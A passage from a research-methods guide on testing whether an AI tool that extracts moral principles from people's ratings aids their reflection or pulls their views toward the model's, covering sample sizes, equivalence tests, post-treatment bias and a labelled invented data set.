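| Import | Low | Low | Above 0 | Near 0, sometimes above* | Mostly remains* |
| Generic principles | Low | High* | Near 0* | Near 0 | Mostly remains* |
| Extra time | Possibly high* | High* | Near 0* | Near 0 | Mostly remains* |
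| Demand | Possibly high* | Low | Near 0* or above | Near 0, sometimes above* | Mostly gone |
| Chance | Possibly high* | High* | Near 0* | Near 0 | Mostly gone |

The own-minus-yoked difference is the most useful measure because it should be near zero if the effect comes only from generic principles, extra time or chance. It is less decisive against import, which model pull, fit and faithfulness measure better. It is also less decisive against demand, because people may feel more bound by a principle that sounds like their own.

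Some of the table's entries are less certain than they look. Pull can be above zero under reflective aid if a person's own commitments lead toward the model's opinion, and an imported view can fade. Results will also usually mix several rows, so researchers should use the table to decide which comparisons to make rather than to choose a single row as the explanation.

### How many people

Suppose that coherence scores have a standard deviation of 15 and that a 3-point difference between two arms is the smallest worth finding. That is $d = 0.2$. Researchers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. With a two-sided 5% test, each arm needs

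$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{0.2^2} \approx 392.$$

Baseline scores can reduce this number. If the analysis uses each person's starting score as a covariate, to help predict the final score, only the unpredicted part of the final score counts as noise. According to Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, this multiplies the required sample size by $1 - \rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the starting and final scores. With $\rho = 0.65$, the requirement falls to 227 per arm.

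That correlation may be too high. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 such correlations from 20 health trials and found an average of 0.50, with lower values over longer intervals. Rehren's study found a higher correlation for single moral dilemmas, 0.67 after a week, but a coherence score depends on small differences between ratings and could be less reliable than the ratings themselves.

| Analysis | People per arm for $d = 0.2$ |
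|---|---|
| Final scores only | 392 |
| Baseline as covariate, $\rho = 0.65$ | 227 |
| Baseline as covariate, $\rho = 0.50$ | 294 |
| Change from baseline, $\rho = 0.65$ | 275 |
| Change from baseline, $\rho = 0.50$ | 392 |
| Average of two baselines as covariate, all correlations 0.65 | 191 |

Subtracting the baseline is worse than using it as a covariate in both of these cases, and at $\rho = 0.50$ subtraction doesn't reduce the number of participants needed. It can also mislead, because the change in a score is correlated with its starting value, usually negatively, as *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) explains. If one arm happens to start 2 points lower and $\rho$ is 0.50, regression to the mean alone gives that arm an extra gain of 1 point.

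A pilot study can estimate $\rho$, but it has to be large enough. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of shoulder exercises whose planners cut the target from 91 people per group to 34. A 24-person pilot had suggested less variation between patients, and the planners also allowed for a correlation of 0.5. An estimate of 0.5 from 24 people has a 95% interval from about 0.12 to 0.75. In the finished trial, the correlations averaged 0.44.

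Detecting an interaction takes far more people than detecting a main effect. Suppose the own-minus-yoked difference is 4.5 points with one extracting model and 1.5 with the other. The main effect is the average of the two, 3 points, and the interaction is the gap between them, also 3 points. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, shows that the interaction's standard error is twice the main effect's, so the study needs four times the total sample. With $\rho = 0.65$, that means 1,816 people instead of 454. If the differences were 3.75 and 2.25 points, the interaction would be half the main effect, and the study would need 16 times the sample, or 7,264 people.

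A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction half that size. In Gelman's simulation, the few interaction estimates that reached significance averaged more than three times the true value. A claim that a feedback tool helps only young people, or only analytical ones, therefore deserves strong suspicion if the study was designed to measure the average effect.

### A few comparisons fixed in advance

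With eight arms, half a dozen measures and two time points, researchers could make hundreds of comparisons, and some would be significant by luck. For the smaller version, three planned comparisons are probably enough:

- coherence in the own arm against the yoked arm
- coherence in the own arm against the unaided arm
- model pull in the own arm against the unaided arm

The simplest way to allow for several tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The protocol *Design of a randomized controlled trial of physical training and cancer (Phys-Can)* builds the correction for three tests into its sample size. Doing the same here, with $\rho = 0.50$, raises the requirement from 294 to 393 people per arm. To have 400 per arm at the retest, researchers would need to recruit roughly 3,000 people if dropout and exclusions matched Rehren's. Holm's method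 is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Researchers can still report analyses outside the planned list as exploratory.

Researchers also need to test the comparison they care about directly. Suppose own principles beat unaided reflection by 3 points ($p = 0.01$) and yoked principles beat it by 2 ($p = 0.10$). The difference between the two arms is 1 point, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the results don't show that own principles work better than yoked ones. It would be a mistake to conclude from the two p-values that only a person's own principles work. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, describes this mistake as a common reason why underpowered studies of interactions seem to succeed.

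### Cases and models are samples too

The results should apply beyond these 40 cases, which represent a much larger set that the researchers could have written, just as the participants represent other people. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, explain that if researchers average over the cases and analyse only the variation between people, they will too often find significant effects that disappear with new cases.

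A mixed model, which estimates several sources of random variation together, avoids this. If $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s result on case $j$ (or on a pair of equivalent cases), one version is

$$y_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{arm}} + \gamma x_i + u_i + v_j + w_{j,\text{arm}} + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\beta_{\text{arm}}$ is the effect of the arm, $x_i$ is the person's baseline, $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow people and cases to differ, and $e_{ij}$ is leftover noise. The term $w_{j,\text{arm}}$ allows the loop to help more with some cases than others. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar model for 7,455 human judgments about whether an AI or a person had written a text. That model has random terms for participants and for 678 texts, but none that lets an explanation's benefit vary by text. Omitting such a term can make a result seem more certain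 to hold for new material than it is.

More participants can't make up for too few cases. Suppose the loop moves ratings in the predicted direction by 4 points on average, but this effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 10. Even with unlimited participants, the standard error can't fall below $10/\sqrt{20} \approx 2.2$ points with 20 cases, and power can't exceed about 40%. With 80 cases, maximum power is about 94%. Researchers can give each participant a random selection of cases from the larger pool.

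Rules of thumb from other fields don't determine the sample size for this experiment. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments with repeated measures, for example 40 people responding to 40 stimuli. Here each person belongs to only one arm, so differences between people add much more noise, and 40 people per arm would be far too few to detect a small effect.

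Extracting models raise the same issue. Judd and colleagues give the example of a new therapy for depression, where the result should hold for other therapists as well as other patients. An experiment with two extracting models is like a trial with two therapists. Treating the two models as a random sample would help little, because two models provide almost no information about how much models vary in general. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests the memory of six language models, reruns its main analyses with the models treated as a random sample, but acknowledges that six is too few for a precise estimate. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises basing conclusions on many items rather than on the few models tested. For the feedback loop, it seems best to analyse the two models separately, look for the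 same pattern in both, and claim nothing about other models.

### Claiming that import is absent

A non-significant result for model pull doesn't justify a developer's claim that the tool has no influence of its own, since a study with 20 people would nearly always produce one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes a better method. Researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, then test whether the data rule out anything larger. They do this by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within those limits.

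Suppose researchers decide that an extra pull of 0.05 is the smallest that matters. Someone 40 points from the model would then move 2 points closer than they would without it. Four kinds of result are possible:

| Extra pull | Standard error | Significant at 5% | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.020 | No | −0.01 to 0.05 | Undecided, since the upper end is just over 0.05 |
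| 0.02 | 0.015 | No | 0.00 to 0.04 | No import large enough to matter |
| 0.02 | 0.008 | Yes | 0.01 to 0.03 | Some import, but too little to matter |
| 0.10 | 0.020 | Yes | 0.07 to 0.13 | Import large enough to matter |

The top two rows have the same estimate, but reaching the smaller standard error takes nearly 80% more people. For limits of $d = \pm 0.2$, Lakens calculates that each arm needs 429 people for 80% power when the true effect is zero. Researchers who care only about movement toward the model can test the upper limit alone, which takes about 309 people per arm.

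Choosing the limit requires a judgment about how much influence matters, and a developer who sets it at 0.30 can make a lot of influence look like none. Lakens suggests using the smallest effect a study can reliably detect when no better standard exists. For import, that would give small studies an advantage by allowing them wider limits. A limit based on how much influence users would object to, and fixed before data collection, is much easier to defend.

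### Why researchers shouldn't adjust coherence for pull

If coherence and pull both rise, controlling for pull does not isolate reflective aid, because the feedback affects both. When people in different arms moved equally far toward the model, any remaining coherence gain can't be assumed to be reflective aid.

Take an invented example with 100 people in each arm. Half are ready revisers, who would gain 10 points of coherence by thinking alone, and half are reluctant revisers, who would gain 2. The loop adds exactly 3 points for everybody, and moving toward the model contributes nothing to anyone's coherence. In the unaided arm, 25 of the ready revisers and none of the reluctant ones move toward the model. In the loop, all 50 ready revisers and 25 of the reluctant ones do. The average gains are:

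| Group | Unaided | Loop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| People who moved toward the model | 10.0 | 10.3 | 0.3 |
| People who didn't | 4.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |

The adjusted analysis finds an effect of 0.3 points and attributes the other 2.7 to import, although import produced none of the gain. It fails because it compares different kinds of people. Everyone in the loop who kept their original judgments is a reluctant reviser, while those who did so in the unaided arm include 25 ready revisers. The same adjustment would exaggerate the benefit if the people who gain most from reflection were the least likely to follow a model.

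Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, demonstrate the problem with real data. They told some of 1,182 Americans that Donald Trump had named a Colorado judge as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping the judge in office by 0.214 on a four-point scale. Afterwards, they asked participants how far the judge's politics were from their own. When they controlled for the answers, the effect shrank to 0.057 and was no longer significant. When they split the sample by those answers, support seemed to rise by 0.257 among people who felt politically close to the judge and fall by 0.460 among the rest. The endorsement had changed who felt close to her. Of 75 experimental studies they reviewed from leading political science journals, 46.7% had controlled for or selected on something that the treatment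 could have affected.

Selecting people based on something the treatment affected causes the same problem as adjusting for it. Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which election officials answered 70.5% of emails from senders with white names and 64.8% of those from senders with Latino names. Comparing the friendliness of the replies leaves out the officials who didn't answer, and the sender's name affected which officials those were. A feedback study has the same flaw if it compares only people who accepted their principles, or who passed an attention check after reading them.

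Researchers should report coherence and pull as separate outcomes for everyone they assigned. They can also group people by something measured before assignment, such as how far their first ratings were from the model's. The best way to test whether import produces coherence is to deliberately change the amount of import by varying the extracting model.

### An invented data set

The following results are made up. They are for the four-arm version, with 400 people per arm at the immediate test and an average starting coherence of 60 in every arm. Later coherence scores are adjusted for the baseline.

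| Measure | Own | Yoked | Prior-only | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence after the session | 68.0 | 65.4 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| Corrected fit to original held-out ratings | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Firm verdicts kept | 92% | 91% | 91% | 95% |
| Model pull after the session | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Coherence two weeks later | 66.0 | 64.0 | 63.8 | 63.9 |
| Model pull two weeks later | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

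The standard error of a difference between two arms, allowing for variation between people and between cases, is 1 point for coherence and 0.02 for pull. At the retest, with fewer people, the standard errors are 1.2 points and 0.025.

People who saw their own principles gained 3.0 points more than people who wrote principles for themselves, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 5.0 ($p = 0.003$). They gained 2.6 points more than people who saw a stranger's principles, with an interval from 0.6 to 4.6 ($p = 0.009$). Their pull was 0.10 higher than the unaided arm's, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.14 ($p < 0.001$). All three results remain significant after Holm's correction.

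Coherence and pull both rose, but it is unlikely that participants became more coherent by adopting the model's opinions. People in the yoked and prior-only arms moved just as far toward the model and ended up about as coherent as people who worked alone, so moving toward this model evidently doesn't make people more coherent by itself. The pull in the own and yoked arms differs by only 0.01, with a 90% interval from −0.02 to 0.04, so the data rule out a difference of 0.05 or more. The extra coherence appeared only where the principles came from the person's own ratings, and those principles fitted the original held-out ratings much better than a stranger's did.

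The pull remains and is large enough to matter by the 0.05 standard. Someone who started 30 points from the model ended about 3 points closer to it than they would have by writing their own principles. The prior-only principles had the same effect, so the effect didn't depend on the model having anyone's ratings. People who read the model's principles also gave up a few more of their firm verdicts.

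This invented tool both aids reflection and imports the model's views. The aid is modest, at 2.6 points ($d = 0.17$), and the feedback moves people's judgments about a tenth of the way to the model's. It isn't clear that the aid lasts, because the own-minus-yoked difference two weeks later is 2.0 points, with an interval that includes zero (−0.4 to 4.4). At that point, the extra pull toward the model is still 0.07, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.12. A developer who advertised the gain in coherence without mentioning the pull would be misleading users.

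The four arms can't rule out that part of the 2.6 points was imported from the model. This would happen if people in the own arm moved toward the model on exactly the cases where doing so made their judgments more coherent. Researchers could add a second extracting model that leans the other way and check whether people become equally coherent around different verdicts.

Slightly different numbers in the table would change the conclusion. If coherence in the yoked arm had reached 67.8, or pull in the own arm had been 0.25, we could not confidently take the gain over unaided reflection as evidence that the feedback aided reflection.

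### Questions to ask of a published claim

A reader who sees a claim that some AI tool helps people reflect on their values can put these questions to it:

- What did the comparison group do, and for how long?
- Did anyone see principles that came from another person?
- How did the researchers score coherence, and would someone who gave every case the same answer score well?
- Did they record the model's own answers to the cases?
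- How did they separate movement toward the model from random variation?
- If they report no influence, what is the largest influence that their data leave open?
- Does the analysis include everyone they assigned, or only those who finished, passed later checks or accepted the principles?
- Did they adjust for anything that the tool itself could have changed?
- How many outcomes did they measure, and which did they name as the main one before they saw the data?
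- How many cases and how many models did they use?
- Did the effect appear on new cases, and was it still there weeks later?
- What result would have led them to conclude that the tool was importing its own views? If no result could have, the experiment didn't test for it.
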